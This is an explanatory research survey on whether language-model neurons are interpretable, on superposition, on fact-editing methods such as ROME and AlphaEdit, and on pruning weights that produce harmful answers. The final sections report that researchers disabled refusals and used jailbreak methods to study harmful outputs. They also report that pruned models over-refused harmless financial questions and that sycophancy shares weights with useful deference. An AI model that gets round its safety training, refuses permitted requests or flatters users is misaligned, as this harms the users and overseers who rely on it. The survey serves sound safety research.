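Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier parts of the model activate it and which later parts use its output, then grouping these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

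The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though this test was fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with values simulated token by token from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

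Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's function by its interactions with other parts of the model, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question. A mode is therefore different from a concept, and a neuron with a single mode could be active on texts about very different subjects if it has the same function in all of them.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found that neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic through its fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated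 concepts at once.

A neuron can have one simple effect on a model's output even if unrelated texts activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely. It is active when the model writes the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it writes the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who looked only at the texts would see a mixture of computer security and the Bible. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

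Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model recall a fact incorrectly. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still understand how the model recalled it.

A fixed vector may not always have a single meaning for the rest of the network. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, John Hewitt (2026) experimented with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one.

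A neuron's activation also varies in strength, and neurons act together, so a network could respond to a single neuron in several ways too. Hewitt trained his vectors specifically to have these effects, so they show that a network can respond to one direction in several ways, but not that this often happens with ordinary neurons. Still, because it is possible, reading a neuron's output vector can't replace testing the neuron's effects.

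### How many neurons does each token need?

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

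Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token. The other dense families showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
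|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The rise doesn't show that neurons mix concepts, because a larger model may compute more about each token and use a separate neuron for each result. But the rise does mean that someone who can describe every neuron still has to piece together a great deal to explain a single prediction.

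If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is needed on about one token in five. A neuron involved only in processing mentions of the Titanic would be needed far less often. Either many neurons serve fairly general functions, or a minority are needed almost all the time and raise the average. The study didn't label the neurons, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

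The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when its shared expert is counted. This expert is always on, unlike the experts the model chooses for each token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including it, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit.

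Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look more selective than they are. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, may send an expert only a few kinds of token, so a neuron in that expert will respond to few kinds even if it isn't selective itself. In two of these models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. It isn't clear whether this applies to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

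### Doubts about the larger claim

Cammarata's essay drew a lot of criticism. According to *Media Monitor*'s report on the *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

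Potts's charge that this is only a hunch is somewhat weaker now, because he made it in October 2026, before Goodfire published its measurements in November. Hilton's objection still applies, because most neurons could have describable functions even if researchers understand very little of what a model does with them. Cammarata himself says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

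Another objection concerns the texts that researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that safety researchers want to anticipate a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that works only on ordinary text is of limited use to them. The post suggests testing descriptions of neurons on

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself,
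- nonsense and tokens that cause models to behave strangely,
- system prompts, which give a model its standing instructions, and similar documents that developers emphasise in training,
- and prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

Incomplete descriptions of neurons can also make it risky to remove a concept. Suppose researchers test a neuron on encyclopaedia articles and so describe it only in terms of chemistry. If the neuron also helps the model recognise manipulative prompts, a developer who ablates it to remove the model's knowledge of chemistry could unknowingly make the model easier to manipulate.

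### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Most of the evidence for readable neurons is compatible with superposition elsewhere in the network. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from neuron polysemanticity. A network could store thousands of overlapping features in its residual stream and still have neurons that each do one describable thing.

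Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues against such superposition in typical transformers, at least if they are well trained and close to full capacity. One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons all add their vectors to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, or about 112 neurons per dimension, so some interference in the stream is unavoidable.

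Another reason is noise. If features overlapped in the neurons as well as in the stream, each layer would add interference from both, and Linsefors thinks the total would be too much. A network could in principle correct the errors, but she thinks doing so probably isn't worthwhile.

Her last reason comes from parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. The method rewrites a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

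W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Here v_c is the direction that piece c reads from, and u_c is the direction it writes to. The method trains the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Sparse autoencoders are used to find the concepts that a model represents, whereas this method is used to find the operations that it performs. Linsefors cites results from VPD, a version of the method developed at Goodfire. In the MLP layers, VPD found fewer "alive" subcomponents (those that the model uses) than there are neurons.

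The method found fewer subcomponents than neurons in the MLP layers. This is evidence against superposition there, because we might expect it to find more subcomponents than neurons if the layers performed more operations than they have neurons. But the method may miss operations that the model rarely uses. And even if there are fewer operations than neurons, each operation could still involve several neurons, and each neuron could take part in several operations.

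This view requires an explanation of how a model can know more facts than it has neurons. One possible explanation is that a model recalls each fact with a combination of neurons, which fits what Shone and Dunlap found. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five neurons from a thousand. Most of those combinations would be too similar to each other to be useful, but the usable ones could still far outnumber the neurons. Each neuron would then have an interpretable role and also help recall many facts.

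Superposition in the residual stream makes it hard to work out how neurons interact, even when each neuron is readable. Each neuron reads from the same stream that all the earlier ones write to, so two neurons can appear to have a strong connection just because their directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they don't help the model. A large interference weight can link two parts of a model that are never active together. Researchers at Anthropic disagree about whether neurons are polysemantic. These three, who all work there, still describe neurons that way, on the grounds that each contributes to several features depending on the context.

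### Words with several meanings

Some neurons look polysemantic because language is ambiguous. If a neuron responds to "bank" both in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers, it counts as mixing two unrelated concepts by standard measures. But the neuron may just detect the word "bank", before the model's processing separates the word's two meanings.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often this happens. They took 407 words with at least two distinct senses from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the sense of every word. They compared the neurons active on pairs of sentences that had the same word or different words, and the same meaning or different meanings. For example, two sentences about a river bank share both the word and the meaning, while a sentence with "bank" and one with "lender" can share only the meaning.

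In all nine models they tested, with between 110 million and 70 billion weights, sentences with the same word but different meanings had more neurons in common than sentences with different words but the same meaning. They express the excess as a ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

Each term is the average overlap for that kind of pair. R is above 0 if a word's form contributes more overlap than its meaning does, and 1 if form accounts for all of the overlap. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, which is consistent with the model gradually resolving which meaning applies. R averaged 0.45 in the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B.

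SAE features have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words responded alike to both senses of a word, and an autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. One feature in GPT-2 responded to 232 of the words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and was active on nearly half of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa think it encodes the form of words, though a feature active that often can't detect any particular word.

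Word ambiguity doesn't explain most apparent polysemanticity. When the researchers adjusted a standard measure to account for it, only about 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons previously classed as polysemantic no longer qualified. They describe this as a conservative estimate.

They also tested whether they could remove one sense of a word and leave the other. For 53 words in GPT-2, they replaced the activations of about 142 neurons with their averages. They chose neurons that respond mainly to sense A, mainly to sense B, or to both alike ("sense-blind" neurons), or chose neurons at random. They then measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text.

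| Neurons ablated | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating the neurons for one sense mostly harmed that sense. Ait Hou and Hwa measure specificity by the difference between the two changes, which averaged 1.59 for the sense neurons and 0.24 for the sense-blind ones. Most of this specificity came from sense B. For sense A, the harm of 0.55 was smaller than the improvement of 0.64 from ablating random neurons, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm is noise. Less than 1% of neurons were strongly selective for a sense. Ablating them changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the same number of sense-blind or random neurons in models with up to 345 million weights, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with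 12 or 13 billion.

### A readable neuron can serve many tasks

A neuron can have one easily described function, such as detecting the word "bank" or producing the word "John", and still serve more than one concept. If a developer ablated the "John" neuron to remove a model's knowledge of password cracking, including the tool John the Ripper, the model might also become less likely to name the author of the fourth Gospel, because both names require producing "John". In the terms used earlier, this is sharing by need.

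A network can therefore have individually interpretable neurons without being modular. Similarly, each letter of the alphabet is easy to recognize, but deleting letters to remove one word from English would damage many other words. If a model recalls facts with combinations of general-purpose neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's results suggest, ablating neurons to remove a single fact may also damage others.

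Csordás and colleagues found a clean module for addition by searching for the weights that addition depended on, without needing to know what any neuron represented. Removing part of a network can harm other tasks that depend on it, and without an ablation, a description of that part can't establish whether any do.

Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's neuron circuit also damaged other tasks. This is compatible with the neuron studies of 2026, because the damage could occur even if every neuron in those circuits had exactly one job, as long as several tasks needed those jobs.

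Readable neurons are still useful to someone who wants to remove knowledge. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to examine whether unlearning methods really remove hazardous knowledge. A good description of a neuron can also help a developer predict what else ablating it will damage, if the description covers what the neuron contributes to the output. The automated description of the "John" neuron covers only what activates it, so a developer relying on that description might not think to test the model on names.

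## How far does editing one fact disturb others?

Model editing changes a small set of a network's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, such as which city the Louvre is in. It tests whether the network stores facts separately, since editing one separately stored fact should leave all the others unchanged. Li and Subramani list editing among the applications that assume circuits are modular.

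A single edit usually has little effect on similar facts about other subjects, unless the prompt also mentions the edited subject. It does much more damage to other facts about the same subject. Thousands of edits to one model cause wider damage, which newer methods have reduced but not eliminated.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a link from a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (is in the city of) to an object (Seattle).

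They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts. They added random noise to the subject's initial vectors to obscure its identity, then restored the original activations at one token and layer and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

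At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP block had almost no effect. Tracing therefore points to a range of middle layers rather than a particular block.

ROME edits one block in that range, and treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of the block's neuron activations at the end of the subject's name. The value is the block's output, Wk, which contains what the model recalls about the subject. An edit has three steps:

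1. Compute the subject's key, k*, by averaging the activations over several short texts that end with the subject's name.
2. Search for a value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer.
3. Change W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so C shows which directions many keys share.

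### How much of an edit reaches another fact

We can calculate what the edit does to another fact by multiplying the new matrix by that fact's key, k:

Ŵk − Wk = s(v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the full intended change, so s is the fraction of that change that also applies to the other fact. s is 1 when k is the edited key.

If C is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, s is the cosine of the angle between them, so a cosine of 0.3 means that 30% of the edit leaks. C reduces leaks along directions that many keys share. If the two keys overlap only in a single direction, and C is nine times as large there as elsewhere, the leak falls to (0.3/9) / (0.3/9 + 0.7), or about 4.5%.

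Small leaks add up over many edits. Suppose 1,000 edits each leak 0.03 of a full edit onto the same fact. If the signs are random, the leaks mostly cancel, and the total is about 0.03 × √1000 ≈ 0.95, or roughly one full unintended edit. If the signs were all the same, the total would be 30.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives a similar result and concludes that overlap between a model's representations of different facts determines how much successive edits interfere. It found such overlap in every language model it examined. The overlaps averaged zero, which fits the assumption of random signs, but their distribution had heavy tails, so most pairs of facts barely overlap and a few overlap a lot. Because one leak of 0.5 contributes as much as about 280 random leaks of 0.03, an average over many facts can hide severe damage to a few.

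The formula also implies that editing one fact about a subject can disturb other facts about it. ROME's key depends on the subject and barely on the relation, so the model looks up the Space Needle's height with nearly the same key as its city, and s is close to 1. The only safeguard is a penalty, in the search for v*, on changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".

These leaks are changes to one block's output, and not all of them change the model's answer. Later layers may absorb or amplify a small leak, so we also need to test the model's behaviour.

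### Facts that should stay the same

Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements. An edit might change the Eiffel Tower's location in the model's answers from Paris to another city. The test then measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the newly inserted one for neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre, for which "Paris" is still correct.

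After a single edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer almost every time on the original question and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. Its score on neighbouring subjects fell only slightly, from 78.1% to 75.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the new facts equally well but reduced the neighbour score to 40.4%.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) showed that this test misses a serious side effect. After ROME was used to edit GPT-2 Medium to say that the Louvre is in Rome, mentioning the Louvre also led the model to say that Obama was born in Rome. The paper's harder version of the test, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each question about a neighbour. The scores below are for single edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading each edit over several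 layers, and it can insert many facts at once.

| | Neighbour score, CounterFact | Neighbour score, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The unedited model also does worse on the harder test, probably because the prompt contains a wrong answer that it can repeat. The model edited with ROME scores 0.04 lower than the unedited model on the original test and 0.30 lower on the harder one.

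Leaks between keys probably don't explain most of this difference, because a neighbour's key should be much the same whether or not the prompt mentions the edited subject. When the prompt does mention it, the edited block outputs the whole of v*, and later attention heads can carry that to the end of the prompt, whatever the question was. The search for v* may also produce a stronger signal than ordinary recall, since in the Louvre example the edit greatly raised the model's score for its top answer. If this explanation is right, the stored facts are fairly separate, and the interference comes from the attention heads that read them.

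### Facts that should change

Some spread is desirable, because one fact often implies others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these implied changes ripple effects and built a test for them, RippleEdits. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question check that the model's other answers change to match:

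- whether the brother now has Prince as a sibling,
- what Prince's sibling does for a living,
- who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are (the founder was Prince),
- and who the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson are, which is Prince's full name.

Two more kinds of question check that the edit doesn't change other facts. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister, and his mother should be the same person as before. The test includes only edits that worked and questions about facts that the model knew beforehand.

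Three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model and method. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject, but rarely to facts that the new fact implies. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on questions that combine the new fact with another one. Scores were lower for well-known subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on each edit. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

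ROME also scored only 37.6% in GPT-2 XL on unrelated facts about the edited subject, such as Prince's mother, even though the model had answered these questions correctly before the edit. Its score on neighbouring subjects in CounterFact had dropped by less than 3 points. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because RippleEdits requires the model to write the right answer, while CounterFact only requires it to prefer that answer to one alternative. But we should also expect a difference if facts about one subject share a key.

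An edit can therefore spread both too far and not far enough. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing the Space Needle's location doesn't change which landmark the model says Seattle is famous for. Yet the same edit can change what the model says about the Space Needle's height. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations, which don't always match the connections people see.

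Even when an edited model answers wrongly, the edit has usually changed its answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, got wrong after ROME edits. It gave the old answer to 20.5% of them, and for the rest it declined to answer or gave another wrong or unrelated answer.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", worked much better. In LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. So the model can often infer the consequences of a new fact, but changing a stored association doesn't make it do so. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because each method's score covers only the edits that worked for that method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns about this problem in its own use of RippleEdits, where 18 to 99 of 100 edits counted, depending on the condition.

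### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing finds where a fact is stored and editing works by changing that place, as ROME's success might suggest. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they traced how much each layer contributed, edited the fact at nine layers in turn, and checked whether edits worked better at the layers that tracing had identified.

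The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but edits within that range still changed them.

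ROME may not be a fair test of tracing, because its average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, but tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was no better at predicting how well neighbouring facts survived, so editing a fact at its apparent location doesn't make the edit more specific.

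This result doesn't show that facts are spread throughout the network, because an edit at one layer can outweigh what another layer adds to the residual stream. The original fact may still be in the weights. A fact could have its own separate location even if edits elsewhere can override it, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited weights held the fact. The difference between overriding a fact and changing it where it is stored matters more for removing knowledge, as in unlearning, than for correcting it.

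Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, compared edits inside and outside circuits in GPT-2. They defined each task's circuit as the individual weights that best reproduced the model's answers. To find these weights, they trained a mask that kept either 50% or 5% of all weights. The tasks covered facts such as "A cat is a kind of animal", rules of grammar, and tendencies such as avoiding risk. They then fine-tuned either the circuit or the remaining weights on false statements, such as that a British Shorthair is a kind of dog.

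Ge and colleagues found that the circuits resisted these edits. When they trained only the half of the weights that made up the circuit for facts, the median probability of the new answer was about 0.04%. When they trained only the other half, it was about 99%. A random half of the weights was no harder to edit than its complement. They compare this resistance to confirmation bias in people.

This seems to support the idea that the circuit contains the facts, but a circuit for a rule of grammar resisted the same edits. The resistance may instead arise because the circuits were chosen for their ability to reproduce the original model's answers. The results do match one finding from Hase and colleagues, that a new answer doesn't have to be stored where the old one was.

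Ge and colleagues also found that any two of the 5% circuits shared between 13% and 18% of their weights, compared with 5% for random circuits of that size. This is a Jaccard index of about 0.07 to 0.10, against 0.03 by chance, and is close to the median of 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found when they counted connections between components. Any two circuits therefore overlap more than chance would predict, but most of the weights in each are not in the other. Ge and colleagues didn't ablate the shared weights, so their results don't show how much the tasks depend on them.

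### Thousands of edits in one model

Keeping a model up to date, or removing a whole subject from it, requires changing many facts, and the unintended changes to other facts accumulate. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent this by restricting each edit to directions that other facts don't use.

They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P that removes every direction those keys occupy, so that PK₀ = 0. If Δ is the change that an edit would make to W, they apply ΔP instead:

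(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

The outputs for all the protected keys stay exactly the same, however large the edit is. In the leak formula, s is zero for each of these keys.

In practice the protection is only approximate. A key in Llama 3 8B has about 14,000 dimensions, one for each neuron in the block, and 100,000 varied keys will normally use all of them to some extent. Since no direction is completely free, Fang and colleagues keep those that the sample uses very little. The method also couldn't protect every fact, even in principle. If the edited subject's own key were among the protected ones, P would reduce it to zero and the edit would do nothing. The projection can't protect other facts about that subject either, because they depend on the same key.

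Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time, and then ran the CounterFact test.

| | Prefers the new answer | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |

MEMIT lost 38 points on neighbouring facts and AlphaEdit lost 22, so the projection prevented a little under half of the damage. AlphaEdit did better on zsRE, a question set in which the facts that should stay the same are chosen at random. Accuracy on those facts fell from 31.9% to 18.5% with MEMIT but was 32.6% with AlphaEdit. However, Meng and colleagues had already warned that zsRE is not a sensitive test of damage, because edits mostly harm closely related facts.

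*BetaEdit* (2026) measured the leakage more directly, by how much edits disturb knowledge from the model's original training. Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's. The paper attributes this to the approximate projection, which lets a little of each edit through. This can be consistent with AlphaEdit's better score on neighbouring facts, because a disturbance can build up inside a model before it reverses the model's preference between two answers.

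Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main results on the original three models, including a neighbour score of 69.0% for Llama 3 8B. They then tested up to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to about 3,000, the most Fang and colleagues had tried, but got worse after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage also varied among newer models. Making 2,000 edits to Llama 3.2 1B reduced its neighbour score from 85.1% to 60.0%.

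Later methods try to stop the leaks from accumulating. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes several, including one that updates the set of free directions as edits are made. *ManiEdit* (2026) uses a similar constraint to protect earlier edits from later ones, which greatly reduced interference over 500 edits. In a longer test, the method was still robust after 1,000 edits, but AlphaEdit began to fail only well beyond that number. Protecting earlier edits is also a different goal from protecting the model's original knowledge.

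Another approach is to look for better units to edit. *Knowledge in Superposition* recommends separating a model's knowledge into parts before editing them. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, did something like this with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. In the smaller model, ablating the most active features in the residual stream reduced the probability of the right answer by 85%, compared with 45% for the neurons that an existing method had linked to the fact. The features also responded more selectively to related facts than the neurons. An erasure method based on these features removed private information more reliably than neuron-based methods and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

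Part of this advantage may come from using the residual stream, which combines the output of many layers. But features from the MLP activations still reduced the probability by 73%. Li and Subramani found, however, that features were no more specific than neurons for whole tasks. Features may therefore be more useful for isolating single facts than skills.

Most of these tests measure only the effects on other facts. Suresh and Hariharan also tested edited models on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning, and whether they refuse unsafe requests while still answering safe ones. Large numbers of edits made the models worse at all three, even though none of the edits was about refusals.

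## Is producing harmful answers separable from ordinary ability?

To give a harmful answer, a model needs facts and skills that it also uses for harmless work, and a tendency to use them harmfully. Removing the tendency might damage ordinary ability less than removing the knowledge. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this by setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero. The modified models became much worse at producing harmful answers and lost little on most standard benchmarks. But they became reluctant to answer some harmless questions, and they kept much of the underlying knowledge.

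### Choosing which weights to remove

The researchers collected about 400 harmful requests, with answers written by a copy of the model whose refusals they had disabled. For each weight w, they computed a score:

I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss on the harmful answer, which is lower when the model is more likely to write it. Setting w to zero changes the loss by about −I(w). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Weights with large negative scores therefore support harmful answers. The method leaves weights with positive scores alone because they work against harmful answers.

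Many of the weights that support harmful answers also matter for ordinary text, since a harmful answer still has to be grammatical. The researchers therefore scored every weight again on about 400 harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, because a large effect in either direction means that the weight matters. They then pruned (set to zero) the set difference

S(p, q) = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for harmless tasks)

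In Llama 3.1 8B, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. If the remaining weights are 0.001% of the model, there are about 80,000 of them out of 8 billion.

Some of the separation comes from the method, because the subtraction spares the weights that harmless answers depend on most. The experiment can show whether the remaining weights still matter for harmful answers.

### What pruning took away

The main tests covered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and relevant its answer was. These models normally refuse harmful requests, so the researchers used several known methods to bypass safety training, and in the hardest tests they also disabled refusal.

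With refusal disabled, pruning reduced the harmfulness score by 82% in Llama and by 95% and 91% in the two Qwen models, and it lowered accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 5 percentage points. The pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. They usually refused when refusal was not disabled.

Those figures come from requests in the same collection that the researchers used to find the weights. More of the ability survived on a separate collection, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Some of the difference may come from the choice of p and q, but at a score of 0.46, the largest model could still give many useful harmful answers.

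Performance on code, mathematics, factual knowledge and simple reasoning stayed fairly close to that of the intact models. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model. Average accuracy on reasoning and language benchmarks fell from 63% to 58% in Llama and from 66% to 62% in Qwen. The researchers used trivia accuracy to choose p and q, so the trivia result isn't an independent check.

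Pruning impaired instruction following the most. Orgad and colleagues found that the pruned models refused too often, and they infer that some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusal.

Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. Pruning random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect on harmful answers or benchmark scores. Pruning the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful answers less than pruning the top ones, especially under the hardest tests. In Llama, it also damaged instruction following more.

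### Damage that benchmarks miss

Financial advice is a useful test for side effects because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as help with insider trading, and to answer many others. Orgad and colleagues asked their models harmless financial questions before and after pruning.

| | Refused, before | Refused, after | Apologised, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% |
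| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0% | 1.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 45.9% |

The Qwen models usually apologised but then answered, whereas Llama mostly declined. None of the standard benchmarks would have shown that Llama had nearly stopped answering ordinary questions about money.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found a similar problem with sycophancy, the tendency to accept a user's false claims. The study used the same method to prune 1,000 weights from each of two models. The models became less sycophantic, and their general abilities stayed largely intact. But they became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source, such as an expert or a reference work, gave them the right one.

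To see whether the two behaviours depend on the same weights, the researchers repeated the search using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before (a Jaccard index of about 0.2). That is far above chance for 1,000 weights out of billions, but well below the 70% to 85% overlap between two searches for sycophancy that differed only in their sample of examples.

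The two behaviours also rise together across unpruned models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Sycophancy seems to be partly an excess of useful deference, so it is hard to remove the weights that support it without losing some of that deference. This makes it a better example than harmful answers of behaviours sharing weights because they both need them.

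### Sharing between kinds of harm

Writing malware and writing hate speech require different knowledge, so a model might use separate weights for each. To test this, Orgad and colleagues used only one category of harm to search for weights, then measured the effect on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as those for malware that steals personal data.

Pruning the weights for one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. For example, pruning the weights found with malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped much more with one another than with a set for trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero.

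An earlier abstract of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* described the weights as general across harm types. The later version claims only that the harm types share components. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because one harm type's weights can matter for another even if both also depend on other weights.

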